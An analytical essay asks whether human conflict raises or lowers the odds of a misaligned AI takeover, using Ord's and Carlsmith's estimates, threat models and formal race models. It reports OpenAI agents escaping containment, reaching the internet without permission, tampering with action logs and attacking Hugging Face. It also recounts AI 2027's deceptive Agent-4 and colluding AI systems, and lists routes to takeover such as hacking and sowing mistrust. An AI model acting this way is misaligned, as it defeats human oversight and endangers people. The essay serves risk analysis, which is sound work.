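# Does human conflict raise or lower the odds of a misaligned AI takeover?

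## Stating the question so that it can be answered

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual worry is about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. How a takeover could happen and how to prevent it may depend partly on how human groups treat one another. Countries that arm against each other, threaten each other or fight will probably build and use AI differently from countries on good terms.

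Human conflict could plausibly raise or lower the odds of a misaligned AI takeover. Rivals in a hurry may skimp on safety work and give control of weapons to software that nobody understands well. But a war may also wreck the supply of AI chips, or make armies guard their computers so closely that a rogue program can't spread. A single conflict could have all of these effects, so to estimate its overall effect, we first have to define a takeover and decide which world without the conflict to compare it with.

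### Misaligned AI and takeover

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand. They do this in large part by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score is only a proxy for what they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this goes wrong. Capable systems often find ways to earn the reward that their developers did not intend. A system that behaves perfectly in training may do so for many different reasons, and training does not reveal which. It may then act quite differently once deployed. Frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes testing a less reliable check.

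The argument that wrong goals could lead to takeover is that an AI system, whatever its goals, will probably achieve more of them if it has more resources and influence and nobody can switch it off. It need not be hostile to anyone. Rendall and colleagues think the main danger is that AI causes harm as a by-product, for instance by using up resources people need. It is unclear how far to trust this argument. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

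Models already sometimes act against their developers' wishes. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. So a leading developer can lose control of its models, but the incident is much weaker evidence about takeover, which requires AI to gain lasting control.

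A misaligned AI takeover could be sudden or gradual. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the Oxford philosopher's work, quotes Ord describing both an AI system that seizes control of the future and a slow process in which people hand an ever larger share of power to AI systems. A government that dominates the world with AI that obeys it would be a different disaster, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. Under this definition, a war could lower the chance of takeover by destroying the industry that would have built the AI, but that would not be a reason to favour the war.

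### Four kinds of conflict

Human conflict means hostile competition between human groups, from arms races and crises to war. Companies competing for customers may also cut corners, but they do so in peacetime too, so commercial competition needs to be treated separately.

In an arms race, rivals build up their strength against each other without fighting. The standard case is the Cold War, when the world's nuclear warheads rose from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, according to *Great power war*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A political crisis is shorter, and leaders believe that war may be close and have little time to decide. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters went after it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it.

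A limited war is restricted in place, aims or participants. Russia's war in Ukraine is limited in this sense, though terrible, because the great powers (the world's most powerful countries) have not fought each other directly there. A great-power war is one in which they do fight each other directly. The last was the Second World War, which killed 66 million people according to 80,000 Hours.

The effect of conflict on the pace of AI development depends on the kind of conflict, and an average over all kinds would not describe any of them. An arms race plausibly speeds up AI, since governments spend heavily on it while chip factories keep running. A war over Taiwan plausibly slows it down, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there. A limited war far from the chip plants and the AI developers may not change the pace of research but still give armies a reason to try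 out autonomous weapons. A crisis is usually too short to change how much AI anybody builds, though it could lead a government to trust a system it has not finished testing.

The four kinds of conflict can also lead to one another. An arms race may end in a war, so anyone estimating the effect of the race has to decide whether to include the wars it might start. A government choosing whether to enter the race should include them, but an analyst who wants to know how the race affects safety work this year should leave them out.

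### The net effect, and Ord's risk factors

The net effect of a conflict is the chance of AI takeover with the conflict minus the chance without it:

net effect = P(with the conflict) − P(without the conflict)

A positive net effect means the conflict makes takeover more likely. If the chance of takeover would be 10% without a given war and 12% with it, the net effect is plus two percentage points.

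Ord set out a similar idea in *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. An existential risk factor is anything that raises total existential risk, whether or not it could do the damage alone. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compared great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills people by causing lung cancer and other diseases.

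Ord explained how to estimate the size of such a factor in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He asked how far total existential risk would fall if war between great powers were ruled out for the coming century. He guessed that it would fall by about a tenth of its value, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total at one in six, so the fall would be about one in sixty, or more than one percentage point, which is far more than the risk he attributed to asteroids. He added that factors can overlap. Removing a second factor achieves less if removing the first has already eliminated some of the same risk, so the shares of different factors need not add up to one.

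Ord offered his estimate of a tenth as a personal view, without a model, and it covers many risks besides AI takeover, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It also measures the effect of removing the threat of a war that may never happen. If a war had an even chance of happening and did harm only if it happened, the war would add twice as much risk as the threat of it. Ord was also inclined to count the Cold War as a "cold" example of great-power war, so his estimate includes the effect of removing a lot of tension as well as the fighting.

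The 80,000 Hours guide treats tension itself as the risk factor. It describes a "tension metre" that would have read high throughout the Cold War, even though the superpowers never fought each other directly. Its author puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, higher than the 22% the same author derives from an adjusted record of past wars. The guide estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly does serious damage to humanity's long-term future this century. That range excludes the route that matters for takeover, which the guide mentions only as a further possibility: conflict could break down international coordination and so make it more likely that someone deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system by mistake.

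Neither source therefore gives the number. Calling conflict a "risk factor" can also presuppose that it raises the odds. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, pairs the term with its opposite, the security factor, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. The same war could be a risk factor for nuclear catastrophe and a security factor for AI takeover.

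### A formula with four terms

Ord also left a pattern for breaking the chance of takeover into parts. His figure for losing control of the future to AI this century was 10%. He got it by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that they then fail to stay in charge. The first number has aged badly: Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade. The method is still good. It needs more parts, though, because a conflict may slow the building of AI and at the same time make whatever AI does appear less safe. One version is

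P = b × d × f + (1 − b) × r

where P is the chance of AI takeover. The other letters refer to a critical period, the years in which AI first becomes able to take over if it is misaligned and poorly guarded.

- b is the chance that somebody builds takeover-capable AI during the critical period.
- d is the chance, if somebody does, that the AI is misaligned and that people give it real power, such as control of weapons, money or important computer systems.
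- f is the chance, if both of those things happen, that the defences then fail. Defences include monitoring, computer security and the ability to shut a system down.
- r is the chance of takeover if nobody builds such AI until later.

The critical period has to have fixed calendar dates, chosen beforehand from the AI progress expected without the conflict. Otherwise, a war that delayed AI by ten years would also move the critical period ten years later, and the estimate would not count the delay.

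The first half of the formula multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, because every step has to happen. The second half covers the cases in which the critical period passes without takeover-capable AI. There, r combines a whole series of later steps into one number, because guesses about a more distant future hardly justify more detail.

Rearranging the formula makes the role of delay plainer:

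P = r + b × (d × f − r)

A lower b reduces the chance of takeover only if d × f is larger than r, that is, if AI built in the critical period is more dangerous than AI built later. This is often true if people use the extra years to learn how to align AI, but it may be false if the delay comes from a war that leaves the survivors poor and suspicious of each other. Because d and f are multiplied, a conflict that doubles d does little harm if defences almost always hold, but a great deal if they don't.

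The main ways in which a conflict could move each term are these:

| What the conflict does | Term | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pour money and chips into AI | b | up |
| Fighting, blockade or sabotage cuts the supply of chips or electricity | b | down |
| Developers drop safety work to keep pace with a rival | d, f | up |
| Armed forces give AI systems weapons and command tasks early | d | up |
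| Armed forces refuse to depend on systems they cannot predict | d | down |
| Rivals hold back because both fear losing control of AI | b, d | down |
| Governments start to treat AI as a matter of national survival | d, f | either |
| Wartime security makes computers and weapons harder to break into | f | down |
| Secrecy keeps rivals from warning or helping each other | d, f | up |
| Leaders lose interest in AI risk because the war absorbs them | d, f, r | up |
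| The conflict leaves behind lasting hatred, or new treaties | r | either |

Most of these effects occur together with others. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time available for alignment research, draw money and staff away from it, and make the rivals more secretive. Because the terms multiply, one cannot calculate each effect separately and add the results. One has to change all the terms that the conflict would change, recompute P, and subtract the original P.

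### When AI progress causes the conflict

AI may also make conflict more likely. A country that leads in AI could gain economic and military strength very quickly, and 80,000 Hours warns that a rival who sees this coming may feel pushed to strike first, or to race ahead despite the dangers. Rendall and colleagues point out that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. They say this might not happen over AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction and because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They also think an AI race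 would raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan leads to war.

Even if conflict and loss of control over AI rise together, the first may not have caused the second. Suppose that over a few years US-China hostility and the number of AI models escaping control both rise. Hostility may have caused the increase in escapes by crowding out safety work. Or fast progress may have caused both, since more capable models are better at escaping and also more frightening to a rival government. In the second case, ending the hostility would not change the number of escapes.

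To isolate the effect of a conflict, we can take AI progress as it stood when the conflict began and count only what the conflict changes afterward. If a breakthrough in AI frightens one country into attacking another, the danger from the breakthrough itself would exist with or without the war, so it isn't an effect of the war, but the extra billions that governments then spend on military AI are. Long rivalries are harder to assess this way, because AI progress and hostility drive each other for years and any starting date is somewhat arbitrary.

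### Choosing the comparison case

Harmony is usually the wrong comparison for a particular conflict, because it is seldom what the conflict replaces. Harmony between great powers does occur, and 80,000 Hours gives as examples much of the nineteenth century after Napoleon and the years after the Soviet Union fell.

In the Taiwan example, if war had not broken out, the United States and China would most likely have gone on distrusting each other, with American export controls on chips still in force and each side's generals asking for AI. Developers would have felt much of the same pressure to save time on safety. Because that pressure exists with or without the war, the war's effect is only what the fighting changes, for example by damaging chip supply, tightening security or rushing weapons into use. The same war would look far worse compared with a world of friendly cooperation, but most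 of the measured difference would come from the choice of comparison.

The world without the conflict can even lack something useful that the conflict led people to create. Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis that they set up a direct line between their governments, as Wiblin and colleagues recount. Without that crisis, the two governments might have gone longer without the line.

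Observers also disagree about how tense the present peace is. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not clearly act as if it is racing the United States to superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. If they are right, there is less racing in peacetime than that talk implies, and a crisis that started a real race could raise the risk of takeover more than if the two countries were already racing.

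## Choosing a threat model and a takeoff speed

A threat model is an account of the steps by which a takeover would happen. The same war can seem to raise the odds of takeover under one threat model and lower them under another, because the hard steps differ. Threat models also tend to differ in takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the best-known arguments, a single system takes over after an intelligence explosion, many deployed systems fail together, or humans slowly lose influence.

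### One system takes over after an intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, hold the starkest view. In their 2025 book they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, threatening human survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In the fast-takeoff version, a developer trains a system that is good at AI research, and the system helps build better successors faster than people can follow. One successor has goals nobody intended and behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

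In this scenario, human conflict can matter only before a vastly superhuman system is loose, because such a system would beat a united humanity as surely as a divided one. Before then, rival governments may pay for larger training runs, and distrust may stop them from agreeing to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. A war could also cut the supply of chips.

In the formula from the previous section, P = b × d × f + (1 − b) × r, this view puts d and f close to one. A race that makes developers careless then adds little risk, because care would seldom have prevented a takeover. Suppose b is 60%, d × f is 90% and r is 50%, which gives a 74% chance of takeover. Carelessness that raises d × f to 95% increases that chance to 77%, while a war that delays AI and so lowers b to 40% reduces it to 66%. Under this model, conflict therefore matters mainly through its effect on the pace of AI and on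 the chance of an agreement to stop.

A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis unproven. The review leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. If alignment is only moderately hard, careful developers often succeed where careless ones fail, so a race could do much more harm than in the example.

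### Many deployed systems fail together

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubts that a catastrophe would start with one powerful, malicious system catching its makers by surprise. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while they lose the things they actually care about. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, because doing so is often a good way to score well. These systems cooperate as long as it benefits them, while people come to depend on them.

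People might not notice the problem building up. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes AI systems that are numerous, fast and deeply expert in their fields. Today, someone who applies AI to a new field usually has to understand that field quite well. AI may take over the work of applying AI to new fields too, and then fewer people would know how anything works.

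Conflict matters much more here. Christiano expected the point of no return to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. During a war, people may not dare to switch off a faulty system that they could otherwise manage without for a week, because the enemy could attack while it was off. Several failures at once would also make it harder to tell sabotage from malfunction.

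A war cannot trigger this kind of takeover before people depend on such systems. Conflict mainly increases the power people hand over (d) and makes the safeguards more likely to fail (f). It does not create the underlying fault, because companies reward measurable success in peacetime too. With b at 60%, d at 50%, f at 30% and r at 10%, the chance of takeover is 13%. A crisis that raised d to 60% and f to 50% would bring it to 22%, even if the amount of AI in the world stayed the same.

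### Humans lose influence gradually

Humans could lose control to AI gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI does most of the work and most of the policing, every state could become like an oil state, and citizens might still vote but with little effect.

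Competition between states speeds this up. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Rivalry also deters countries from the obvious remedy of limiting AI, because a country that does so alone may end up weaker than neighbours whose citizens have already lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such limits depend on international coordination.

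They also cite the historian Charles Tilly for the idea that states became more responsive because they needed their people's labour, taxes and military service. Governments that needed motivated soldiers, for instance, had a reason to extend political rights, so past wars sometimes left citizens with more power. A war fought mostly by machines would not give governments that reason to extend rights.

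Some of the process would happen without conflict, because firms would still replace workers to save money and officials would still automate paperwork. A crisis lasting a few weeks would have little effect on a change that takes decades, unless it left behind emergency powers or automated agencies that nobody later dismantled. A large war might even slow the change by interrupting technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume this progress continues uninterrupted.

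This model fits the formula badly. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked while the institutions around it stop serving people, so no system is strictly misaligned. The outcome can still be a takeover, with AI in lasting control against human wishes. d counts this outcome only if it includes obedient systems inside institutions that people no longer control. The process also has no clear beginning or end, so much of its risk may fall after the critical period, in r.

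| Threat model | Where conflict enters | Where it cannot matter | Terms it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system takes over after an intelligence explosion | Funding, chip supply, chance of an agreement to stop | After a vastly superhuman system is loose | b up or down; r either way |
| Many deployed systems fail together | Early handover of power; a war or crisis that sets off the failures | Before people depend on the systems | d and f up |
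| Humans lose influence gradually | Pressure on states to automate; failure of joint limits | The automation that firms and officials would carry out anyway | d, f and r up; b down if war interrupts progress |

### Which of Carlsmith's premises conflict can change

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for takeover into six premises and gave each a rough probability, conditional on the premises before it. He considered AI that can plan, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

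| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | How far conflict could change it |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such AI | 65% | Mostly changes the date |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Little, since the incentives are strong already |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Somewhat: the technical problem stays the same, but rivalry makes unsafe versions more attractive |
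| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A lot |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | A lot |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Hardly at all |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. The fourth premise depends on what people are willing to deploy. He names military conflict as one case in which some might knowingly risk their own death or permanent loss of power. The fifth depends on whether people can correct a failure once they see it. He thinks frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, but governments at war would find it hard to agree on a ban.

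Carlsmith's first two premises now look close to settled, since companies are racing to build such systems and have come a long way. If we treat both as certain, the other four give about 10%. Suppose a conflict then raises the fourth premise from 65% to 75% and the fifth from 40% to 55%. The total rises by about six percentage points, to about 16%. Those increases are made up, and they leave out any delay the conflict might cause. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. People's estimates of the danger of AI in general differ by far more than most conflicts could change them.

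The premises are also less independent than they appear in the table. Carlsmith gave the third only 40%, partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on safety. That reason weakens if the AI arrives decades sooner, so a conflict that speeds up AI could raise the third premise's probability even if no developer became less careful.

### How fast takeoff might be

Carlsmith warns against treating all dramatic takeoffs as the same. A takeoff can be fast while several developers stay level, or slow but concentrated in one developer. Conflict matters in both cases but in different ways, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to correct mistakes, while a concentrated one frightens rivals.

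Evidence that takeoff could be fast has grown over the past year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

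Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding each further improvement. Economists measure this balance with a number called the returns to research effort. Fully automated research keeps accelerating if the number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the number stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

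Several bottlenecks could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need chips, some tasks may resist automation, and a big training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on chips mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. They also say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists other sceptics, some of whom say that the whole argument for an explosion depends on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

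The most extreme forecasts come from models in which capability would reach infinity on a finite date. The usual equation is

rate of improvement = k × A^p

where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and growth of this explosive kind happens whenever p is greater than one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality AI improves in steps, and each trip round the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no step can ever take less than, say, a week, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large the steps are. Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely.

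Ord doesn't find this reassuring. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year and widen the gap between rivals. If one developer reached that speed three months before another, it would gain two and a half years of progress at the old pace before the second got there. Ord expects wider gaps to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

How governments respond to such a gap depends on what they think the winner gets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance" camp, which expects the first developer of superintelligence to overpower everyone else, and an "extinction" camp, which expects the developer to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance. A government that believes in dominance has reason to race or even attack a rival that is pulling ahead, while one that believes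 in extinction has nothing to gain from winning. A third camp, "replacement", expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, so in its view a lead in AI matters about as much as a lead in any other important industry.

Christiano's view has become more urgent. In 2021 he guessed on the podcast AXRP that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, November 2026). The first statement is about expected loss and the second is about the risk of takeover, so they can't be compared directly. But three years is a very short horizon for someone whose best-known account of AI failure was partly about a slow failure.

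### Would unity help against a superintelligence?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would win whether or not humans were united, much as a strong chess program beats a beginner no matter how many other beginners give advice. This is plausible for a system far enough ahead. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies theories of war to fighting between humans and AI. He also sets aside the case of a vastly superior AI, saying that strategic models apply to it no more than to people stepping on anthills. The models do apply across a wide middle range, in which a misaligned AI has roughly human-level power and faces hard choices about how to deal with people.

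Human division could decide the outcome in that range. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still win by outnumbering them and controlling more resources. They would need chips, money and somewhere to run. Carlsmith lists ways to get these, including hacking, paying people willing to break the law, and weakening institutions by sowing conflict and mistrust. If two governments already hated each other, the AI would have less conflict and mistrust to sow. If a program copied itself into computers in both countries, each government might suspect the other of sending it, and neither would readily let the other's engineers in to remove it. Wars also tend to leave institutions weak, and Goldstein adds that an AI rebellion in a state with weak institutions could end with AI running the state.

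The attack on Hugging Face was an early example of AI at this weaker stage. Chan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People found out, and no rival power was sheltering the agents.

But the weaker stage helps people only if it lasts long enough for them to act and the AI shows signs of misalignment. A tenfold speed-up could shorten it to months. Carlsmith also expects visible failures to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people would catch, so a misaligned system might behave perfectly throughout this stage and act once people could no longer stop it by uniting. To guard against such a system, rivals would need to agree on inspections and limits beforehand, without proof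 of danger. So even if a superintelligence would always win, human conflict affects whether anybody builds one, how much power it starts with and whether people stop it early.

### Rivalry in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how rivalry could affect a decision about a possibly misaligned AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has automated its research and finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The leading Chinese company is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

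In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the lead. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Both countries give their AI systems factories and armies to keep up with each other. The American and Chinese systems then make a deal disguised as a peace treaty, and the resulting AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, finds proof of its disloyalty and shuts it down. OpenBrain builds more transparent models instead, and keeps its lead because the American government pools other companies' computing power with OpenBrain's. Humans stay in charge, but very few of them hold power.

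A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent and reveal steps that an abstract argument misses. One is that rival AI systems might make peace at the expense of the people who built them to compete. Another is that OpenBrain can slow down without falling behind only because it has a lead. If a war had destroyed much of its computing power, slowing down could have put it behind.

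AI 2027 can't show how likely its events are. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. The two endings also don't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the United States and China are rivals in both, and the difference is how the committee responds. To measure that effect, we would need a third version with the same technology and no competitor two months behind. The committee might still have carried on in that version, to make money or because the evidence against Agent-4 was ambiguous.

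### Before, during and after the critical period

A conflict that comes years before the critical period has time to change budgets, treaties and factories. It can affect how much AI exists when that period begins, how well people understand it, and whether rivals are used to talking to each other. But some of these effects fade. A country may rebuild a bombed chip plant within several years, so if the critical period is ten years away, the bombing may hardly change b.

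During the critical period, there is less time to change how much AI exists and more reason to worry about what people do with it. A general may connect an untested system to weapons, or a government may ignore a warning because it came from an enemy. In the model where many systems fail together, this is the worst time for a crisis. If a takeover has already happened, a later war between humans makes no difference. If nobody has built takeover-capable AI by the end of the period, later wars affect the odds through r. A late war could also break safeguards that had held until then, which the formula doesn't account for.

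Takeoff speed affects how likely a conflict is to fall in the critical period. If a serious crisis has a 5% chance of breaking out each year, the chance of at least one is 5% in a critical period of one year and about 40% in a critical period of ten years. A slow takeoff gives people more time to learn from failures, but it also leaves more time for a conflict to start. A fast takeoff is less likely to coincide with an unrelated crisis, but it may cause a crisis itself if a rival that is falling behind decides to strike first.

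If Christiano's three years are about right, most of the critical period falls before the end of 2029. The present rivalry between the United States and China would matter a great deal, because it already affects spending, secrecy and trust. A war that began in 2032 would come too late to change b, even if it destroyed many chip plants.

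## Estimating how rivalry changes the safety margin

A safety margin is the time, money and performance that a developer gives up to reduce the chance of losing control of its AI. The developer might test a new model for three more months, keep it off the internet, or choose a slower design that people can monitor more easily. Each of these puts the developer at a disadvantage in a race. If rivalry shrinks the safety margin, it raises two terms in the formula: d, the chance that the AI is misaligned and people give it real power, and f, the chance that the defences then fail.

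Rivalry's effect on the safety margin is hard to measure directly, because nobody can rerun history without the rivalry. Researchers have instead used mathematical models of races to work out what the effect depends on.

### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model. Several teams, such as companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

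A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of reasoning at the upper end of this scale. A government thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance its rival will build one and either lose control or dominate everyone else. If the government considers all these outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence.

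The easiest case to solve has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the follower is behind by Δ (delta) and the leader has chosen a safety level s. To win, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. So the follower gains by cutting corners if

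s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s × e > Δ

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to do this, so it chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. A lead of 0.3 means that the leader can set its safety level 0.3 higher than the follower's and still match the follower's score. The chance of disaster is then:

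| Enmity | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.3 | none | 83% |

A change in enmity has a very large effect when the leader is moderately ahead, but little effect in a near tie until the enmity is almost gone. A follower that is only slightly behind will cut corners on safety even if it has just a mild preference for winning.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales. The model assumes that somebody builds the AI, so it doesn't help estimate b, the chance that anyone builds takeover-capable AI during the critical period. Its chance of disaster corresponds roughly to d × f.

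### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, a team does not know even that, which they thought was close to the state of AI research when they wrote: groups knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu). A high μ means that skill and resources matter more than cutting corners. With n teams, the winner's safety level, again up to a maximum of 1, is

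- μ / (e × n) with no information
- c / (e × n − e + 1) with private information
- Δ / e with public information, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
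| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | none | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | none | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when information is private and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it is weak or that a rival is close has a reason to take more risks. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on μ.

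A conflict can change several of these quantities at once. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 know each other's capabilities. Their chance of disaster is 67%. If a confrontation leads governments to merge them into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance is still 67%. The greater hostility alone would raise the risk, but the smaller number of teams offsets it.

### Luck and secrecy

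In the basic model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a team's score is higher than its rival's by L, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × L))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With L at 0.3, the team wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ / e, as in the basic model. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners buys only a small improvement in the odds.

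Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to get it sooner. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. It now looks much closer, so the AI race is probably more decisive than it was then, and hostility would reduce safety more.

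Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness mainly leads rivals who are far apart to discover the gap and compete less hard.

The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when rivals don't know how far along each other are. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. A conflict that makes AI developers more secretive could therefore help if it hides a close race, or do harm if it hides a wide gap.

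In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser cause a disaster. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because the other side gets part of the benefit. This version fits misaligned AI better than the basic model, because an AI could escape whether or not its developer was winning. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during testing.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

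A real government can also wait before deploying a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a country can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster for both countries. A country that reaches the top level of knowledge first can win with no risk of disaster.

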